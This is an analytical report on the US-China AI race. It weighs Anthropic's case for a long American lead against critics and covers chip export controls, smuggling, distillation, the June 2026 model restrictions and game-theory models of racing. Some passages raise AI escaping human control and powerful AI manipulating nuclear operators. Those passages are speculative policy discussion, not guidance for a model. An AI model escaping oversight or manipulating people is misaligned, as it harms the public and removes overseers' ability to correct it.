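Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to considering only two scenarios. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares the choice between democratic AI under American leadership and worldwide authoritarian AI to the false dichotomies of religious fanatics. He also doubts that AI will divide into an all-American and an all-Chinese system. Perplexity, an American search company, for example, has offered its customers Moonshot's Kimi and, before that, a version of DeepSeek's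 R1 retrained to remove its censorship.

Each of Anthropic's scenarios, which it calls hypothetical, combines things that could happen separately. For example, American models could be two years ahead while foreign customers still bought cheaper Chinese ones, or Chinese labs could stay close while Chinese companies and ministries made poor use of their models. So policies that lengthen the American lead in models would not necessarily bring about the rest of Anthropic's preferred scenario.

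### How soon

Ding, who has worked on AI governance since 2017, complains that the deadline keeps moving and says that AGI has been "always two years away from being two years away". Amodei's January 2025 post on DeepSeek gave 2026 or 2027 as the likely date. The same month, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, wrote in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering. Anthropic's paper is about 2028.

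The complaint fits the industry's record better than it fits this paper. Anthropic writes that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with an arrival in 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei says powerful AI could be one or two years away but could also be considerably further off. He bases the short estimate on a decade of steady improvement and on what he sees at work. Some of the strongest engineers he has met now leave almost all their coding to AI, while three years earlier models could barely write a line of code. By September he was saying that recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He has a product to sell, but readers will soon be able to check the dates he has given.

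The arrival date of powerful AI matters to policy because chip controls bring their benefits early, while some of their drawbacks take years to appear. Ding warns that the controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips and to rearrange its supply chains so that future controls cannot affect them. China will probably not have finished doing that if powerful AI arrives in 2027, but if AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, China may have replaced everything the United States withheld by then.

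### What a country would be ahead in

*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the case for racing tacitly assumes such an advantage is possible. Aschenbrenner defends this assumption openly. He thinks a country with superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could fire them, by finding submarines with better sensors and sabotaging launchers with swarms of mouse-sized drones.

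Amodei thinks the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. He suggests that powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches, though he admits that perhaps none of this is feasible.

Taken alone, that is a reason not to fall behind. Two countries with equally good AI could presumably deter each other, and Amodei accepts that a country with comparable AI could defend itself against drones and cyberattacks. He wants more than equality because he thinks recursive self-improvement could upset any such balance. Someone who expects AI to improve itself only gradually has much less reason to want a large lead.

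Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, thinks the idea of a lead is too vague. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he writes that the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. The best model in September may be second-best in October. He wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to specify which ability they mean, how large and lasting the gap would be, and whether the other side could counter it. Even with a better model, a country would still have to find the minerals, build the factories, maintain the supply lines and train the troops to field drones.

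Several China specialists share his impatience with talk of winning. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, finds that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would look like. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions the belief that the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage.

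Anthropic's four fronts partly answer Bauschard, since they include the use of AI as well as its quality, though not manufacturing. Anthropic's best answer is its argument that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model as good at hacking as Mythos, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before American defenders had anything similar. This is the kind of specific gap Bauschard asks for, and he gives a similar example himself.

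Ding concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might have obliged a Chinese lab to share a model like Mythos with the state, but he cites research that found the rules ambiguous. He also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Anthropic first released Mythos to selected partners, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. The episode shows that it can matter who gets a model first, even if only by a few months. It is much weaker evidence that a lead in AI would let one country dominate another militarily.

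### Weeks or decades

Much of the dispute between Anthropic and Ding is about how long it takes to turn a good model into national power. Anthropic writes that when a model gains a new ability in targeting, hacking or coordinating drones, the government that controls the model can deploy that ability in "weeks, not years". Ding points out that Anthropic's source for this is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated how much AI the drones in that war use.

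Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies (technologies, such as electricity, that improve many different activities) and found that they took decades to spread through economies. Electricity changed armies just as gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through new weapons. An OpenAI paper on international security similarly argues that general-purpose technologies and long-term economic change have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

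The delay comes from reorganising work around the new technology. Ding gives the example of three OpenAI engineers who set out to build a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents could work and checking the results. Ding argues that if three engineers at an AI company had to change their work that much, an army or a whole economy will need far longer to adapt.

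He adds that China is unusually weak at spreading technology. It has strong cloud-computing companies, yet Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He also finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between military and civilian industry. If he is right, China would still be the weaker power even with equally good models, and the United States could manage with a smaller lead than Anthropic wants. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in January 2025 that China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses if the two countries' models were equal.

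Cloud computing is an imperfect guide to what the Chinese state can do, because a police force or an army unit may have to use a new system, while a business can turn down a cloud contract that isn't worth the trouble. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles, though using them well in a war would take much more than buying them.

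Defenders of the short timetable reply that recursive self-improvement breaks the historical pattern. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that used them, AI could do some of the reorganising itself, for example by writing the software that connects a new model to old equipment. A reader who praised Ding's book commented under his ChinAI essay that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of massive improvement in a surprisingly short time. Ding does consider it and answers with the OpenAI example, but that answer is weak if AI soon learns to fix the problems it creates. Amodei says that businesses are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and expects start-ups to help slower companies adopt it or to replace them. Even he thinks that adoption will take years in some places.

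Ding is most persuasive about physical things, since faster AI research doesn't mine minerals or teach soldiers to trust a new system. Feith sees a new kind of warfare in Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders in 2025 and in Ukraine's drone attack on bombers deep inside Russia. Both show what good intelligence and small drones can do, but Feith does not say how much either operation depended on AI, and neither is evidence that an army can adopt a new frontier model in weeks. Cyberattacks are different because the software runs on existing computers and the attacker needs few people. A lead of several months could therefore be very valuable in hacking but make little difference to the size of an army or an economy.

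### What an authoritarian lead would change

Dictators need people to carry out repression, and Anthropic warns that AI may remove that limit. In Xinjiang, China's security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring on a scale that human officers could not match alone. Aschenbrenner imagines a later stage in which robotic soldiers and police obey a single leader perfectly. A coup would then be impossible and protesters could not win over the troops, so a dictatorship might last for ever. He says he prefers democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

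Ding has written about AI surveillance for years and takes it seriously, but he thinks it is a big leap from China keeping up in AI to authoritarian rule spreading around the world. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare this fear with the old American belief that the internet would make countries democratic. They expect Chinese internet infrastructure to do little to increase repression by governments that have not already embraced it. Anthropic replies that Chinese surveillance exports have helped autocrats abroad to stifle dissent, which is a serious harm, although those buyers were already autocrats.

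An American lead would also do less for people in China than the argument suggests. It would protect other countries from Chinese coercion more directly than it would protect Chinese citizens from their own government. Even in Anthropic's preferred scenario, the Chinese government gets the abilities of 2028's American models a year or two later, and surveillance doesn't necessarily require the best model in the world. Amodei admits that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. He fears that even with a balance of power, the world could divide into autocratic blocs that their populations could not overthrow, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He therefore wants democracies to contain autocracies as well as outpace them, and to build an international taboo under which some uses of powerful AI would count as crimes against humanity.

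### Whether a lead makes anyone more careful

Anthropic expects that in a neck-and-neck race, developers in both countries would release models sooner and with less testing, and governments would avoid safety rules for fear of falling behind. Ding isn't convinced that a large American lead would produce safer results, and cites formal research in which the effect of competition depends on the circumstances.

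A lead can only help if the leader uses it to be careful. Amodei describes it as a buffer that would let democracies build powerful AI with more attention to its risks. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing with one another however far behind China was, and a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. Amodei proposes a legal framework that covers all of them, though he complains in the same essay that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest regulation. Without such a framework, a longer lead might just give the companies more time to compete with each other.

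Amodei warns that increasingly autonomous AI could escape human control. Bauschard's more basic objection is that Amodei treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state that owns them when he discusses China. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh armies and industries.

Amodei's argument is less contradictory than Bauschard makes it sound. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei worries both that Chinese projects will run the risk of losing control and that, if they avoid it, they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard's question still matters for deciding how fast to go. Being first is a great advantage if developers can control what they build, but if they can't, the leader is only the first to lose control. Supporters of a lead therefore need to believe that American developers are more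 likely to keep control than Chinese ones, and that staying ahead won't use up the time they need to make their systems controllable.

### A stronger hand in talks

Anthropic supports safety discussions with Chinese experts and says they are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large advantage. Amodei had described the bargain more fully in a 2024 essay, which *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it (the "carrot"). The coalition's worst adversaries would eventually be better off if they gave up competing. His model was Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology.

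China might not wait for that offer. Bauschard cites a report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A growing American lead would then look like "a closing window". Aschenbrenner also predicted a strong temptation to disable an enemy's data centres before its advantage became permanent. He proposed offering China a deal once the United States was certain to win, but by then China could not enforce any promise Washington made. If Beijing expects this, it has reason to refuse the deal or to act before its position gets that weak.

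Features built into chips might one day let each country check what the other is doing with them, but Ding argues that tighter chip controls make China less likely to cooperate on any such scheme. He accepts that the controls might still be justified, but criticises Anthropic for not mentioning this drawback.

### American power and its limits

A large American lead would also concentrate power in the American government and a few companies. Amodei accepts this, and his list of those who might misuse powerful AI to seize power puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second. He also lists AI companies, which he calls "somewhat awkward" for him to say. Democracies normally rely on soldiers and officials who would refuse to turn on their own people, but AI tools could weaken that safeguard because they need few people to operate them.

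His general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He doesn't think existing American law is enough, because the government could probably record conversations in public places legally and use AI to infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

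He is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy, since democracies may need both to defend themselves. He worries most that there could be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He also wants close scrutiny of AI companies, and suggests that they promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda.

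The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* doubts that these limits are enough. When the essay appeared, Anthropic had a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, and its models were running on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. The Decoder concedes that none of this breaks Amodei's rules, but argues that his products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

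The limits Amodei proposes mostly depend on laws that Congress has not passed, and he acknowledges that safeguards in some democracies are already eroding. Building the lead first and adding safeguards later would give the executive branch new powers before anyone could check how it used them. Amodei asks for the lead and the safeguards together, but the chip controls he wants are at least partly in place, while the civil liberties law is only a suggestion.

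## Withholding chips and models from China

The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so there are several years of evidence on whether this helps it keep its lead. China is clearly short of chips. It is harder to tell how much the shortage has held back Chinese models, because their developers have still had access to some restricted chips through smugglers, overseas data centres and American export licences.

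### How fewer chips should mean weaker models

Developers use chips to test ideas, train models and run them for customers. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A lab whose computing power grows more slowly has to train smaller models than its rivals or take longer to train each one.

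Labs find better training methods by testing many, and every test needs chips. Anthropic argues that clever methods therefore cannot replace computing power. The lab with more chips finds more improvements and gets more out of each one, and Anthropic expects this advantage to grow as models do more of the research. Chips also limit how many customers a lab can serve, and therefore how much money it earns to spend on more chips.

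A country can be very short of chips and still produce excellent models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies use only a fraction of their computing power to train frontier models, so a Chinese lab can come close to those models by concentrating what it has on training. The shortage limits China more in scale. It can deploy AI less widely, try fewer approaches and support fewer leading companies, and comparing only the two countries' best models would miss most of this.

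Washington also restricts sales of chipmaking machines, because otherwise China could make the chips itself. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen calls these the most important American controls. In 2018 SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, reportedly ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits, but the first Trump administration blocked such sales. SMIC has been stuck for years at the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020.

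### How short of chips China is

McGuire compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. He estimated that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. Anthropic quotes these figures, which assume that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his lower scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the figures are under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

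Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, later reached a similar result from different chip counts. It estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, which McGuire had called double the highest public estimates, and that it will make 1.5 million in 2026. Epoch still estimates that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and at most 6 per cent. Huawei has made more chips than many analysts expected, but each is rated at about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip.

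Epoch says the immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before Washington restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about the processors themselves. It thinks China could make tens of millions a year if SMIC devoted all its advanced capacity to them, though they would still need memory.

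The 4 per cent figure leaves out the AI chips that Google and Amazon design, those of Huawei's Chinese competitors, and all the American chips already in China, so it is not the ratio between the two countries' computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, a threefold gap before adjusting for quality. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, looked only at computing power produced in 2026 and estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of it as China if there were no exports and no smuggling. Anthropic cites a study that puts the American advantage at roughly 11-fold if Washington tightens its rules. The advantage is large in all these estimates,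 but its size depends heavily on whether one counts new chips or all of them.

Chinese executives confirm the shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that American chip bans were holding his company back and that money had never been the problem, according to Allen. He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, because they had to train on a weakened version of Nvidia's chip. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the lack of chips and computing resources his industry's "most severe problem". These statements are fairly good evidence because the speakers want the controls lifted, and admitting a shortage gives Washington a reason to keep them.

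The executives may still be blaming Washington too much. Chan told Congress that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, lack capital as well as chips. But McGuire notes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese counterparts do, and argues that the Chinese companies spend little largely because they cannot get enough chips to fill the buildings. If Chan is right, lifting the controls would help the big Chinese cloud companies much more than the start-ups.

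### Smuggled and rented chips

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors told the court that the servers held Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips and went through a company in Southeast Asia, Fortune (2026) reported. Prosecutors also allege that the men deceived inspectors with thousands of dummy servers. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that surveillance video showed workers loosening labels on the real servers with hair dryers and moving the labels to the dummies. These are allegations, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

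Anthropic describes the case as the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to a more careful breakdown of the indictment in Converge Digest, a trade publication, the operation involved about $2.5 billion in server purchases in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Leading AI chips cost $25,000 to $60,000 each, by Allen's figures, so $2.5 billion would buy at most 100,000 of them. That would be enough for a training cluster about half the size of the world's largest in March 2025, but far fewer than the million chips that Amodei thought smugglers could not hide.

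Huawei obtained more through its suppliers. McGuire writes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used two dies, so this was enough for almost 1.5 million chips. Epoch cites a teardown that found TSMC processors and South Korean memory in that chip. Some of the Chinese-branded chips that have displaced Nvidia's in China were therefore made largely of foreign parts.

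Renting chips in data centres abroad has been simpler for Chinese labs than smuggling them, and usually legal, because American law controls the sale of chips but has not controlled their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The data centre's owner can end the contract, but until then a lab that rents chips gets the same computing power as one that owns them.

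In January 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access to chips. Extending export controls to rented chips would close a much larger gap than prosecuting individual smugglers, but data-centre owners in friendly countries would lose some of their best customers.

### The licences for H200 chips

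In the same month that Congress was discussing rentals, the administration was making it easier to sell chips to China. It had blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and announced in December that it would also license the much stronger H200. Feith told the Senate that chip policy had become "less clear" as a result. IST also saw mixed signals about US goals.

The January 2026 rule limits sales of each chip to half the number that American customers have bought. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calculated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s. The Institute for Progress (2026), which also published the study by Khan and colleagues, put the limit for all eligible chips at one million. A million chips would give Chinese labs about four times as much computing power as the chips China could make for itself that year. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of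 H200 Exports to China* adds that nobody could feasibly keep the chips away from military users.

A buyer can make up for older, weaker chips by connecting more of them. Khan and colleagues estimated that Chinese labs could use H200s to match the best American training clusters at about 50 per cent higher cost, some of which the Chinese government would probably pay. Unlimited sales would have cut the American advantage in new computing power to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold. The cap prevents the worst of these outcomes, but a million chips would still be the largest single source of computing power for Chinese labs that year.

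So far Beijing has done more than Washington to keep licensed chips out of China. According to Brookings, after the administration allowed sales of the H20 again, Chinese authorities cited security concerns and told AI companies not to buy it, and Nvidia stopped making it. According to the news site Forkast, the American government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, in May 2026, but the deals stalled while the firms waited for permission from their own government.

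McGuire thinks China was almost certainly bargaining for better chips when it refused the H20. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, a Lawfare article critical of the controls, think Beijing discouraged H200 purchases to create demand for Chinese chips. They also take this as evidence that China is not sprinting towards AGI, since a country that was would take the best chips it could get. Beijing hesitated even when Washington offered the H200, a better chip than the H20. That favours Graylin and Rosenwasser's explanation, although Beijing could have been holding out for Nvidia's newest generation.

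### Distillation and access to American models

Chip controls are less effective if Chinese labs can learn from models trained on the chips they cannot buy. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they are based, and Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier developer had gone that far. Anthropic says Chinese labs get around its limits by using thousands of fraudulent accounts to systematically collect Claude's answers. It also accuses them of using American models as research assistants to speed up their own AI work. Such use may be harder to spot than distillation, because an engineer who asks Claude to fix training code looks like any other programmer.

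Some Chinese sources support the accusation in general terms. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" Chinese labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said labs use it to avoid building their own supply of training data. Neither statement shows how much distillation improves the models.

Estimates of how much distillation helps Chinese labs differ. Chhabra puts the American lead at six to nine months with distillation and about 18 months without it, which implies that distillation is worth nine to twelve months. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese labs would fall only about seven months further behind if they lost every benefit of following American developers closely, which presumably includes reading published research and copying product ideas as well as distillation. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far,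 and would presumably put its value even lower. Chhabra's estimate is the highest of the three, and his employer wants stricter rules on distillation.

Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to help here too, because a lab needs computing power to use the answers it collects. It also wants Congress to declare "distillation attacks" illegal and make it easier for American labs to share information about them with one another and with the government. A bill on the subject passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously.

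A ban on distillation is hard to define because researchers and start-ups routinely train small models on the outputs of larger ones. The signatories of the July 2026 open-weight letter asked lawmakers not to restrict the technique. A law against opening fraudulent accounts would burden few honest users, but one against training on another company's outputs would also affect American universities and small companies. Labs in China could ignore that law unless Washington had some other way to punish them.

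### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers stronger

Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls "a cautionary tale, not a template". They write that after three years of restrictions, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and Chinese labs were at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. They suggest that scarcity forced those labs to build cheap, open and self-sufficient technology and give it away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of the traffic among the top models in 2026.

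OpenRouter's numbers measure popularity among developers who compare models, many of whom presumably care about price. The numbers leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Anthropic says businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. The narrowing gap is better evidence, but it does not show what would have happened without controls. Liang's remark about needing two to four times the computing power suggests his company would have done better with unrestricted chips.

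Anthropic's defence has a similar weakness. The company says that the controls have been "incredibly successful" and that Chinese labs are close only because of talent, loopholes and distillation. By that reasoning, a gap of any size supports the controls, because a narrow one just means that they need tightening. The shortage of chips is well documented, but the claim that stricter controls would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months is an untested forecast.

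Another, longer-term objection is that denying China chips gives it a reason to make its own. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, told Axios that export controls always "encourage the development of alternative suppliers". The newsletter AI Central particularly blames the reversals over the H20 and H200, which it says taught Chinese planners that they could lose access to American chips at any moment. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by at least 60 per cent in 2026, to perhaps $12 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*.

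Allen's testimony answers this objection most carefully. He accepts that American pressure greatly increased China's desire for self-sufficiency, and dates the change to 2018, when Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain, although no significant controls applied to it yet. But a stronger desire to replace American technology doesn't make China able to replace it. China came to dominate solar cells without any American export controls, and became a leader in electric cars with the help of Tesla's factory in Shanghai. Allen cites a 2024 study by Bernstein, an investment research firm, showing that China's progress in each part of the chip industry depended mainly on the market and on how difficult the technology was.

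He asks the Senate to imagine that America sold nuclear submarines to China. China would buy them, take them apart and keep paying its own shipyards to build better ones. The comparison fits chipmaking machines, which Chinese engineers do copy. It fits finished chips less well, since owning an Nvidia chip does not teach a company how to print circuits that small. Chip sales might therefore take customers from Huawei without helping it much, as Nvidia has long argued, unless Beijing makes companies buy from Huawei anyway.

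A chip shortage can help Huawei improve its software. Epoch thinks Nvidia owes much of its software lead to the demanding labs that use its chips and report problems. If controls push Chinese labs onto Huawei's chips, Huawei will get the same kind of help. This has barely begun. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that leading Chinese models already run well on Chinese hardware. Running a finished model is easier than training one, however.

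Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. China's push for self-sufficiency is therefore unlikely to offset the controls this decade. It could do so in the 2030s, when Huawei plans to stack its circuits vertically to get around the limits of its older machines.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. It ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most capable models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Under export law, giving a foreigner in America access to controlled technology can count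 as an export. Anthropic could not immediately sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which could have let users carry out cyberattacks. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed the company to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

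The order was a very poor way to keep models from China. Anthropic already refused Chinese customers, so the order mainly affected Americans, allies and the immigrants who build the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that as many as 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American labs were born abroad. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as something no government could take away. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order only helped the company market it. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote in a note quoted by Axios, "You can't rely on something that could be switched off."

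Some of the criticism fell on Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that in an essay earlier that month Amodei had endorsed mandatory tests before release and a government power to block unsafe models, and that the administration used "exactly that authority" on his company days later. Chhabra had also asked the government to consider keeping American frontier models from Chinese firms. Anthropic can hardly object in principle to officials restricting a dangerous model. But Amodei had asked for tests that apply to every developer, and Chhabra for a rule about companies based in China. The administration instead used export law against one developer, without giving detailed reasons, and covered every foreigner. The episode shows that a government may use a new power more broadly than the people who asked for it intended.

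### Controls as a bargaining position

Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade, but does not say what America would offer in return. Chhabra warned the Senate against the most obvious kind of deal, in which America supplies its most advanced technology and China issues licences to buy its rare earths and magnets. He argued that China would honour such a deal only until it could make everything itself. If the controls can never be relaxed, cooperating would not improve Beijing's access to chips, and America would have to offer something else, such as a share in the benefits of its AI.

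The Trump administration has been more willing to bargain. In trade talks with China in 2025, it discussed a version of Nvidia's newest chip. It refused to sell that chip, but then approved sales of the H200 to China. China also has leverage, and it cut off rare earth exports to gain the upper hand in those talks.

Beijing treats the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and its negotiators raised them at the 2024 talks on AI safety in Switzerland. Americans who see chips as a security matter and safety as a separate, shared problem will find this frustrating. From the Chinese side, it makes little sense to help an adversary slow AI down safely while that adversary works to make sure China comes second.

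It isn't clear how much Washington could get in return for loosening the rules. Allen doubts that any change in American policy would persuade China to stop replacing American chipmaking equipment. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 suggests that it would not offer much cooperation on safety in exchange for licences for older chips. Beijing would probably value the newest chips or the lithography machines more, but supporters of the controls most want to withhold these, and would need a very reliable safety agreement before they accepted that trade.

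## What models of races predict about safety

A longer American lead could make developers more careful, as Anthropic expects, but the chip controls that protect that lead could make China less cooperative, as Ding expects. Researchers have studied such trade-offs with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. Their models show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, but they can't measure how dangerous the real race is.

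### A lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that most later work extends or criticizes. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

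A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To do so, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as

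s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this, so

s = min(1, Δ/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and briefly explain that the runner-up's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up and staying behind only 0.3, so it would overtake. When the leader chooses 0.4, overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.2 to the runner-up, so it gains nothing by reducing its safety to win.

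| Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving enmity does. But if the measures that double the lead also double enmity, as in the last row, the leader is no safer than before. In this model, chip controls make the leader more careful only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

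The model gives all teams the same level of enmity, e, but in the derivation only the runner-up's payoffs limit how much safety the leader chooses. If America leads, its developers' safety therefore depends on how much China fears an American victory, not on how much America fears China.

The formula can't show whether Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead is long enough. Δ is the amount of safety a rival would have to give up to catch up, and nobody knows how to convert that into months. Enmity hasn't been measured on a scale from 0 to 1 either.

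### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even their own. Capabilities in the model are random numbers between 0 and an upper limit μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with the highest enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2.

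| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

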